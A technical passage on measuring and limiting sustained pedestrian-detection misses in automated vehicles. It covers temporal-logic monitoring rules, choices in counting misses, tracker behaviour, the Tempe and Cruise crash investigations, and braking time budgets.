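A requirement such as "the detector should not lose pedestrians for long" is too vague for a computer to check. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing sequences of events, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". Older versions assume a fixed set of signals, but the number of people in a street scene changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), developed by researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Southern California, can refer to every object in a frame and compare the same object across frames.

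Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, used a rule that can be written as

□ x. ∀id@x ( C(x, id) = pedestrian ∧ P(x, id) ≥ 0.3 → □ y. ( x ≤ y ≤ x + 4 → C(y, id) = pedestrian ∧ P(y, id) > 0.25 ) )

Here □ means "always", x and y store frame numbers, ∀id@x means "for every object in frame x", C is the object's class and P is the detector's confidence. The formula means that whenever the system reports a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.3, it must report the same person as a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.25 in that frame and each of the next four.

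Software can evaluate such a formula as a number, called its robustness, instead of a pass or fail. For the condition P > 0.25, the number is the confidence minus 0.25. "And" takes the lowest value among its conditions, and "always" takes the lowest value across frames, so one bad frame determines the result. A negative number means the system broke the rule.

Mallick and colleagues tested the rule on ten short dashcam clips from YouTube, four in fog and six at night, each showing a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. They compared the standard detector YOLO with IA-YOLO, which first filters the image to remove haze or change contrast. YOLO violated the rule in all four foggy clips and two of the night clips. IA-YOLO satisfied it in all ten, with robustness between 0.18 and 0.58, although the paper's conclusion mentions some cases in which it fell short in a single frame.

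All six of YOLO's violations have a robustness of exactly −0.25, the value that results when confidence drops to zero. This suggests that YOLO lost the pedestrian completely for at least one frame, but how long the loss lasted can't be determined from this value. A and B would both score −0.25. The paper does not give the clips' frame rate, so the five frames could last 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second or half a second at 10.

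The logic itself can express limits on duration. To allow misses of no more than one frame in a row, an engineer can require that after any frame with a detected pedestrian, at least one of the next two frames contains the same person. A satisfies this while the clip lasts, and B breaks it at frame 8. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, suggest a similar relaxation for object classes, requiring the right class in at least four of five frames. Their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic extends TQTL with statements about where objects are and whether they overlap.

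*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks such formulas while the perception system is running. One of its rules, "consistent detections", requires any object detected with a confidence above 0.8 and well inside the edges of the image to have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Objects near the edges are exempt because a person there may have just walked into view.

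This rule compares each frame only with the one before it, so, like fragmentation, it counts gaps without measuring their length. The first detection after a gap breaks the rule, but the missed frames contain no detected object to check. If confidence is high whenever the detector finds the pedestrian, A breaks the rule four times and B once.

The PerceMon team ran YOLO and a tracker in the driving simulator CARLA, on scenes such as a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing the road. Checking the "consistent detections" rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and half a millisecond with ten, which is fast enough to use in a car. The paper reports only these computing times, not how often the detector broke the rule.

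An earlier study, *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, applied TQTL to the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet. According to USC Viterbi's 2019 account of the study, the most common violations were objects that the detectors missed or misclassified, and phantom objects were also common. The account doesn't give rates or show how long the misses lasted.

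These rules also cannot flag a pedestrian the detector never reports, because each rule begins with a detection. This limitation comes from checking videos without labels. If ground truth is available, the formula can instead start from the labelled pedestrians and require a matching detection within a set time. The rules also depend on the tracker, because a person who receives a new identity appears to vanish even if the detector finds them in every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identities in their own example by hand.

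End-to-end driving systems may not output any objects for a formula to refer to. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) replaces the object list with an embedding, a list of numbers in which a neural network summarises the whole camera image. The monitor measures how close this embedding is to those of chosen example images and applies temporal logic to the result. Rules can then describe kinds of scene, but counting the frames in which a particular pedestrian was missed would still require a way to identify that pedestrian.

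### Choices that change the count

Even an exact formula depends on how the evaluator decides what a miss is. Hoss compiled a checklist of these decisions and concluded that true positives, false positives and false negatives cannot be defined objectively, partly because labelling always involves some judgement. He argues that such counts can support a safety case only if the evaluator states clearly how they were made. In an earlier test of his own, which used a drone to provide the reference positions, he removed every moment at which an object was even slightly hidden from the sensor under test, and the original publication did not mention this.

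If a detector reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, the evaluator can either accept the detection and note the wrong class, or count a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist. The nuScenes challenge follows the second rule, accepting only matches of the same class. At ten frames per second, four consecutive frames of "cyclist" count as a 0.4-second miss under the second rule and as no miss under the first.

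In six KITTI frames that Hekmatnejad and colleagues processed with SqueezeDet, the label for one cyclist changed to pedestrian and back within 0.08 seconds. *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, an Arizona State University patent document on TQTL, gives an example in which the result depends on whether such a change counts as a miss. The example requires the system to keep reporting a cyclist over the next five frames. The video passes once the requirement is relaxed to also accept a confident pedestrian detection within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position.

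A car may well brake for a pedestrian it mistakes for a cyclist, which favours the lenient rule, but a wrong class can still be dangerous. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which the sensors detected the pedestrian but the system did not settle on a class and so could not predict her path. Reporting both counts would show how many sustained misses are classification errors.

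**Occlusion.** Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian for six frames, a parked van then hides them completely for five, and the detector misses them for six more after they reappear. At ten frames per second, the longest run could be:

- 1.7 seconds, if hidden frames count as misses.
- 1.2 seconds, if the evaluator leaves out the hidden frames and joins the two runs.
- 0.6 seconds, if the hidden period ends one run and a new one begins afterwards.

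Hoss gives arguments for both including and excluding hidden road users. A good tracker could follow someone through a brief occlusion, and radar can sometimes detect a person behind a truck because its signal passes underneath. But the car does not need to see behind the truck if its planner always assumes that someone may be there. For the detector alone, the second or third count seems fairer, since a camera cannot show a completely hidden person, but the car still has no information about the pedestrian for 1.7 seconds.

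The first run of misses starts when the evaluator considers the pedestrian visible to the detector, so its measured length depends on the visibility threshold. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels high at 34 metres and 28 pixels high at 60 metres. If a car approaching at 50 km/h first detects the person at 30 metres, the initial miss lasts 0.3 seconds with a 50-pixel threshold and 2.2 seconds with a 28-pixel threshold. The nuScenes benchmark requires at least one lidar or radar point on each labelled object and ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class.

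Computing time can also delay the first detection's arrival at the planner. If a detector needs 0.2 seconds to process each frame, the planner receives the first detection two frames late at ten frames per second, even though the record shows no miss. To judge what information the rest of the car had available, Hoss recommends using the time when the system outputs an object rather than the time when the sensor captured it.

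Ground-truth labels can also be wrong or missing. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistent labels when they ran one of their formulas on KITTI's own annotations. If an annotator forgets to label a pedestrian in the sixth frame of a ten-frame, one-second miss, and the evaluator treats the missing label as the end of the miss, the result is two misses of 0.5 and 0.4 seconds instead of one, though recall hardly changes.

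### Frame rate and labelling rate

A limit stated in frames covers a different length of time when the frame rate changes. At 30 frames per second, the one-in-five rule allows a gap of 0.03 seconds in any 0.17 seconds. At two frames per second, it allows a gap of half a second in any 2.5 seconds. To keep the same time limit, an engineer has to recalculate the number of frames. Half a second, for example, is 15 frames at 30 frames per second, five at ten and one at two.

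The labelling rate matters as much as the camera's frame rate, because evaluators can only count misses in labelled frames. In nuScenes, the cameras record 12 images per second and the lidar 20 sweeps, but the challenge evaluates only two frames per second. A and B were recorded at ten frames per second. If annotators had labelled only two frames per second, they would have labelled every fifth frame, and the result would depend on which frame they labelled first.

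| Labelled frames | Misses in A | Misses in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, 16 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2, 7, 12, 17 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3, 8, 13, 18 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 4, 9, 14, 19 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

With the third choice, the detector seems to always miss the pedestrian in A and always find the one in B. A's result is so extreme only because its misses happen to be exactly five frames apart. B's result is a more general problem, because any miss shorter than the interval between labels can fall between two of them.

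Interpolation can reduce the labelling work. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in half a second, so software can often estimate the boxes between two labelled frames and compare them with the detector's output in every frame. The estimates are less reliable if the person changes direction or is hidden between the labelled frames. nuScenes interpolates the submitted tracks as well as the reference tracks, which can fill in missed frames before the misses are counted.

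When only some frames are labelled, the length of a short miss is uncertain. If a detector running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in one labelled frame but finds them in the labelled frames half a second before and after, the miss may have lasted from one to nine frames. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 12.5 metres in that time.

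## What happens inside the car while a pedestrian is being missed?

The car's planner works from the tracker's list of objects, which can include pedestrians the detector missed in the latest frame and leave out pedestrians it found. How much a sustained miss affects that list therefore depends on when the tracker confirms a new track, how it predicts the track through missed frames, and when it deletes the track.

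### Confirming a new track

Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames per second, confirms a track after three detections in a row and deletes it after five misses in a row. These settings are invented, but simple counters like these are common. A woman steps into the road at 1.4 metres per second.

When the detector first finds her, no existing track is close enough to match the detection, so the tracker starts a tentative one with a position but no speed. In the next frame, the detector finds her 14 centimetres further on. This is inside the gate, the area around a track in which the tracker accepts a new detection as the same object, so the tracker adds the detection to her track. It can now estimate her speed from the two positions, but if each position is typically off by 10 centimetres, the speed is typically off by 1.4 metres per second, as much as her walking speed. After a full second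 of detections, the error falls to about 0.1 metres per second.

The tracker passes a track on only after the third detection confirms it. This wait keeps one-frame false positives from reaching the planner, but it also delays the track of a real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

Each miss lengthens this wait by resetting the count. If misses are independent, three detections in a row take 3.7 frames on average at a recall of 90% and 14 frames at a recall of 50%. A detector that repeatedly finds the woman twice and then misses her once has a recall of 67%, but the tracker never confirms her. A looser rule, such as three detections in any five frames, would confirm her in the fourth frame, but it would also confirm more false positives.

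### Predicting through missing frames

Once the tracker has confirmed the woman, it can coast through a miss. The simplest prediction assumes that she keeps her present speed and direction:

predicted position = last position + speed × time since the last detection

A Kalman filter also calculates how uncertain this prediction is. While the track coasts, an error in the last position stays the same size, and an error in speed adds a position error that grows in proportion to time. Changes in her motion cause the largest errors over longer gaps, since an unknown constant acceleration a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. For an acceleration of 1 m/s², that is 0.5 metres after one second and 2 metres after two.

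The table combines these three sources of error, using assumed typical values of 0.2 m for the error in position, 0.3 m/s for the error in speed and 1 m/s² for the unknown acceleration. Because the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Time without a detection | Error from speed | Error from acceleration | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 0.005 m | 0.20 m |
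| 0.5 s | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.28 m |
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.62 m |
| 2 s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.1 m |

The prediction is nearly as good as a detection for the first half-second, but after two seconds it could place the woman on the wrong side of the kerb. People can also change speed more sharply than assumed in the table. If she stops abruptly just as the detector loses her, the coasted track is 1.4 metres from her after one second and 2.8 metres after two.

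A poor prediction also makes it harder to match a new detection to the existing track. Some trackers match objects by how much their outlines on the ground overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). For a person who occupies a square 0.6 metres wide, an error of 0.5 metres along one side leaves an IoU of only 0.09. The tracker may then reject the match and start a second track, which has no speed estimate and must be confirmed again. A matching gate that widens with the prediction's uncertainty avoids this, but in a crowd it may link the old track to another person.

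With the invented settings, the tracker deletes the woman's track on the fifth miss. This makes the planner's loss depend sharply on the length of the miss:

| Detector misses her for | Planner has no pedestrian for |
|---|---|
| 4 frames | 0 frames |
| 5 frames | 3 frames |
| 10 frames | 8 frames |

In the second row, the planner has no track of the pedestrian for three frames, one when the tracker deletes the old track and two while it confirms a new one. In the third row, the planner has no track for eight frames, six during the miss and two during confirmation. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in those eight frames. Allowing more misses before deletion, like the nine in the stopped-vehicle example above, shortens these gaps, but the planner then relies on older predictions.

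### The probability that a track is real

Many trackers replace the counters with an existence probability, the estimated chance that a track corresponds to a real object. This probability rises with each detection and falls with each miss, and the tracker deletes the track when it drops below a limit.

Suppose a track has an existence probability of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1 that the object is real, and the detector finds real objects 90% of the time. The probability that the detector reports nothing is 0.1 if the object is real and 1 if nothing is there, so one frame without a detection multiplies the odds by 0.1.

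If misses are independent, four of them reduce the odds to

999 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1 to 1

which is a probability of about 0.09. Now suppose the first miss still has a chance of 0.1, but each later one has a 90% chance of following the last. Then the odds are

999 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 to 1

or a probability of 0.986.

| Misses in a row | Existence probability, independent misses | Existence probability, persistent misses |
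|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.986 |

The detector's output is identical in both columns. A tracker that assumes misses are independent counts each one as new evidence that the pedestrian has gone, although the second, third and fourth misses probably have the same cause as the first. As a result, the tracker is likely to delete the track within half a second.

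The first miss should count for more than it does in the table, because in the Markov chain described earlier, a miss follows a detection only about once in 90 frames. If we use that rate for the first miss, the probability falls to 0.92 after that miss, but three more misses lower it only to 0.89.

### A tracker for persistent misses

Motro and Ghosh (2019) built a tracker on this principle in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. For each track, the tracker also estimates whether the object is "detectable". A detectable object produces a detection with the detector's usual probability, and an undetectable one never does. The tracker does not have to determine why an object has become undetectable.

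A detection proves that the object is detectable. A miss lowers the probability that it is. If that probability is d and the detector finds detectable objects with probability p, then after a miss it becomes

d(1 − p) ÷ (1 − dp)

With d and p both at 0.9, one miss lowers the probability that the object is detectable from 0.9 to 0.47. The next miss is then much less surprising, so it is weaker evidence that the object doesn't exist. Between frames, a Markov chain moves this probability back towards a long-run average, because an undetectable object may become detectable again.

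The paper's example is a car that a lidar detector loses for three frames, probably because of its distance and its dark surface, which absorbs the laser light. The track starts with an existence probability of 0.999. If the tracker assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, the probability falls to 0.11. With the "detectable" property, it falls only to 0.875, so the tracker is more likely to link the next detection to the existing track.

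The same tracker also handles false detections that persist. In one KITTI scene, the detector classified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle for several frames. In a simplified calculation, Motro and Ghosh show that four such detections, each with a 15% chance of being genuine, could lead an ordinary tracker to accept the object as real with a probability of 0.998. Their tracker therefore keeps a separate probability that each track is false. Motro and Ghosh assume that false objects rarely move and tend to disappear when the viewing angle changes.

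The tracker was tested on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and 8,307 labelled boxes, with each feature removed in turn. The scores are multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), in percentage points.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without modelling persistent misses | Without modelling persistent false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a strong lidar detector | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones, a lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
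| MonoGRNet, a camera detector, with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Modelling persistent misses added only 0.2 to 1.3 MOTA points, while modelling persistent false detections added 5.2 to 14.1. Motro and Ghosh suggest that few unexpected misses remained with the strong detector, because the tracker already accounted for occlusion and could safely use low-confidence detections. MOTA is also a poor test of modelling persistent misses, since it does not distinguish long gaps from scattered misses. But the result offers little direct evidence that such modelling makes a car safer, and none about pedestrians, who were not in the test.

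### Phantoms and returning objects

A tracker that keeps undetected pedestrians for longer also keeps phantoms, which are objects that are no longer there. With the persistent misses in the table above, the existence probability stays at or above one half until the 45th miss, or 4.5 seconds at ten frames per second. If the woman has turned back and gone into a shop, her track could continue across the road for more than 6 metres, and the car may brake when nobody is there.

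A tracker can use other evidence to delete a track sooner when there is no real object behind it. A probabilistic tracker normally includes a chance that the object has left the area. It can also use lidar to check whether its view of the predicted position is blocked. A missed detection is stronger evidence that the pedestrian has gone when the view is clear than when a parked van blocks it, but it still isn't proof, because the detector may miss someone whom the sensor records clearly.

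The December 2025 simulation in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* tested both kinds of error with two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a safe distance. The simulation concerns vehicles, not pedestrians. The emergency controller braked when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. A lightweight tracker linked detections by proximity and overlap, so unstable detections led to unstable tracks.

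In the highway runs described earlier, the vehicle ahead briefly vanished, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision because the controller treated the returning vehicle as new. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds in normal runs to 0.7 seconds. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% of normal runs.

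Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car never hit anything as a result, but such braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision. When detections flickered on and off in alternate frames, the car repeatedly switched between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

The researchers then changed the controllers but not the detector. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. Like track confirmation, this can also delay braking for a real obstacle. A second change, slowing the car whenever its perception became unstable, reduced collisions after a disappearance from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs and lengthened the average journey by 6.8%. This worked without the missing vehicle's position, because the controller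 only had to detect that perception had become unreliable. A similar rule might help with pedestrians if the controller can detect the instability, but it would not help with a person who has never been detected, because that person causes no instability.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the system's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

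The car's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. The software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
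|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
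| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system never predicted that path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement. When it kept one class long enough to build a new record, it treated her as travelling along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues later produced a similar failure in simulation by breaking the link between one detection and the next.

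Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough by itself, because the system was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk and assigned them no expected destination. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so. It detected an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to intervene. At 0.2 seconds, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, because its design did not allow maximum braking just to soften an unavoidable crash. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car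 hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. The system also capped the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Most of the available time had already passed while the system failed to predict her path.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

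After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also removed the braking delay and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the newer software. In that simulation, the system correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because the software included other changes, the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

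Whether the Tempe crash counts as a sustained miss depends on the matching rule. If a detection must have the right class, the system missed the woman for all 5.6 seconds, or 56 frames at ten frames per second. If any class is accepted, the system detected her throughout, and a miss count would not show the failure.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the investigation's timelines into one.

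The Cruise car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. She crossed its lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). All times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hits the woman. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph.
- 2.0 seconds before: the Cruise car drops her track. Classification and tracking are intermittent from here on.
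- 1.17 seconds before: she separates from the Nissan.
- 0.78 seconds before: she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead.
- 0.3 seconds before: the car correctly classifies her for the last time.
- 0.25 seconds before: the car sends its first braking and steering commands.
- Impact: the car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

The car braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian there. This fallback does not require the system to identify an object. The fallback came 0.53 seconds after the woman entered the lane, and the car travelled about 4.4 metres in that time.

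Ordinary coasting would not have closed that gap. At the first collision, the system estimated the woman's speed at 2.6 mph, or 1.2 metres per second. A constant-speed prediction would have placed her about 2 metres away by the time she separated from the Nissan. If the Nissan kept its speed, it had carried her about 17 metres. Keeping the pedestrian's earlier motion could have helped the system predict her path in Tempe, but in San Francisco the woman's earlier motion became useless for prediction within an instant, even though she was still somewhere close by and injured.

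Koopman argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten her, and that it should have treated the collision in the next lane as a warning. He also says it had time to avoid hitting her, based on Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. But she landed in the lane at that same moment, so the car would have had to react instantly or anticipate her fall. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It agreed that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe. Neither analysis shows how much of the delay came from the lost track.

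The poor tracking had clearer consequences after the impact. The car used its latest tracking data to determine where it had been hit. The relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a less urgent response than a frontal one. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

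Exponent identified the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of this second movement. A map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but did not recognise it as an acceptable place to stop. The harm came from the wrong position rather than the intermittent classification, since the system responded to a collision with any unclassified object as if it were a person. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

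### Detectors that carry memory between frames

In both of these systems, tracking was a separate function that investigators could examine. Newer designs increasingly build memory into the detector. The network may combine features from several recent frames, as FGFA does, or update an internal state with every image. Some networks carry a set of numbers for each object from one frame to the next, which merges detection and tracking.

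If a pedestrian is clear in one frame and blurred in the next two, a network with memory may be able to keep reporting them by using features from the clear frame. But memory can also delay the first detection, as it did with FGFA.

Such a network may report a pedestrian without enough evidence in the latest image, because it may be coasting internally. Its record can then be 1 in every frame even though new images have contributed nothing for half a second, and the reported position may drift as it does in a coasted track.

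This also makes the downstream tracker's rules less reliable. Suppose a reflection looks like a person in one image, and the network's memory causes it to detect the same false pedestrian in the next two frames. The tracker receives three detections in a row and confirms the track, although all three come from one bad image. The existence probability has the same flaw if the tracker multiplies the odds for each detection as though it were new evidence. Misses can also be linked across frames, because a network whose internal state has lost a pedestrian may need several good frames to detect them again.

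A conventional tracker has a deletion limit that an engineer can read and change. A network learns from its training data how long to retain a missed pedestrian, and that time may vary with the person's size, speed or surroundings. Engineers can still measure it by erasing a pedestrian from a run of recorded frames and counting how many frames the network keeps reporting that person. They can then restore the pedestrian and count the frames until the network reports the person again. The two counts correspond to a conventional tracker's deletion and confirmation rules, but they hold only for the scenes tested.

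### Driving networks without an object list

An end-to-end driving network may have no track to confirm, coast or delete. If the network has an internal state, information about a pedestrian can persist there, but without tracks, no list entry shows when that information disappears.

Removing the list also removes some of the failures described above. A network that does not have to classify objects as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" cannot discard a person's motion because the label changed. It also does not have to wait for a third detection before it can adjust the car's path. But it can still fail to respond to a person for a second, and the failure is harder to locate.

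Some of these networks produce object boxes as a side output for training or for display to passengers. These boxes are useful but incomplete evidence, because the part of the network that chooses the path may not use them. A pedestrian could appear on the screen without affecting the planned path, or the car could slow for someone who never appears on the screen.

A more direct test compares the car's response with and without the pedestrian. Engineers take a recording, erase the person from the images, and run both versions through the network. If the planned path and speed are the same, the person had no effect on them in those frames. That may be correct if the person is standing on the far pavement, but if they are walking into the car's lane, it is equivalent to a miss, and engineers can measure how many frames it lasts. The result depends on how cleanly they erase the person, since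 a smudge left in the image could change the planned path.

Crashes also become harder to investigate for the same reason. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the system had recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman several times a second. If a network did not produce these outputs, investigators would have only the sensor recordings, the planned paths, and the commands to the brakes and steering. They could see that the car had not slowed down, but they would need to run experiments on the network to find out whether it had failed to register the pedestrian, lost her after a few frames, or registered her and predicted the wrong path.

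## How many missed frames in a row are too many?

A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts so long that the car can no longer stop in time. How many frames that takes depends on how far ahead the pedestrian comes into view, how fast the car is going and how hard it can brake.

### The time budget

The simplest case is a pedestrian standing in the car's path. The car can still stop if the detector misses this person for no longer than

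spare time = (sight distance − braking distance − delay distance) ÷ speed

The sight distance is the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible. The braking distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. The delay distance is how far the car travels between the first detection and full braking, while the software processes the frame and the brakes build up pressure.

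Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and the pedestrian becomes visible at 40 metres. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s², and the delay is half a second. The car needs 16.1 metres for braking and 6.9 metres for the delay, so the spare time is

(40 − 16.1 − 6.9) ÷ 13.9 ≈ 1.2 seconds

A margin of 1.2 seconds is 12 frames at 10 frames per second, or 36 at 30. A tracker that confirms a pedestrian on the third detection in a row uses up two of those frames, which leaves 10 or 34. If the planner also waits a second for a good estimate of the person's speed, almost no frames are left.

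The budget changes quickly with speed and sight distance. The table keeps the same braking and delay.

| Speed | Visible at 20 m | Visible at 30 m | Visible at 40 m | Visible at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 2.4 s | 3.6 s | 6.0 s |
| 50 km/h | none | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 60 km/h | none | none | 0.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 70 km/h | none | none | none | 1.0 s |

If a pedestrian becomes visible at 40 metres, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 cuts the budget from 12 missed frames to five. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the budget at 50 km/h and the same distance falls to 0.6 seconds, or six frames.

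"None" in the table means the car would hit the pedestrian even if the detector found them in the first frame. In two of the 25 system tests with pedestrians that Borg and colleagues ran on SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system, SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity and the car still hit them. In one, the car was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) when a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away, and it hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the car was travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h) with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and it had slowed to 3.1 m/s when it hit them. With the braking and delay assumed here, the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop in the first test and 16 metres in the second.

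Once the budget has run out, each further missed frame makes the collision considerably worse. If the car is s metres short of the distance it needs to stop, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(2as). In the 50 km/h example, with the tracker's confirmation time left out, this gives:

| Missed frames (at 10 per second) | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 12 | No impact |
| 13 | 13 km/h |
| 15 | 24 km/h |
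| 20 | 41 km/h |
| 24 | 50 km/h |

A car that would have stopped just in time therefore hits the pedestrian without braking if the detector misses them for twelve more frames. If an engineer sets the limit at the largest number of missed frames that still lets the car stop, there is no margin for a wet road or a slow tracker.

The formula also assumes that the pedestrian is already in the car's path. If someone steps out from behind a parked van, the sight distance is the car's distance from them at that moment. A person still on the pavement may be visible much earlier, but then the car also needs time to predict that they are about to cross.

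### One miss in five frames

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) set a much stricter limit in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Their example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road, in daylight and varying weather. A camera near the rear-view mirror records 30 images per second. The car as a whole is required to stop if a pedestrian is crossing.

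To simplify the example, the researchers assumed that people cross the road only at the crossing and that anyone within one metre of it intends to cross. They then worked out that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to it and place each of them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must not miss any of them in more than one of five frames.

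Their reason for the one-in-five rule is that the car's limited computing power may keep the network from finding every object in every frame, but the next component ignores changes that last only one frame. This explains why a single miss is harmless, but not why two misses in five frames, which last less than a tenth of a second at this frame rate, would be dangerous.

The braking calculation behind the 50 metres appears to contain an error. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it covers only 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking, which may be where the figure came from.

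The other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds before it has to start braking. If system delay takes up half a second, one second is left, or 30 frames. The rule allows only one missed frame at a time, so it is far stricter than the stopping distance requires.

However, losing 20 km/h every second means a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², which few passengers would find comfortable. Salay and colleagues use 2.0 m/s² for comfortable braking in their example. At that rate, a car needs 69 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so a pedestrian detected at 50 metres would be too close for a gentle stop. The car can therefore miss 30 frames or none, depending on the braking rate assumed.

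### How the crossing detector performed

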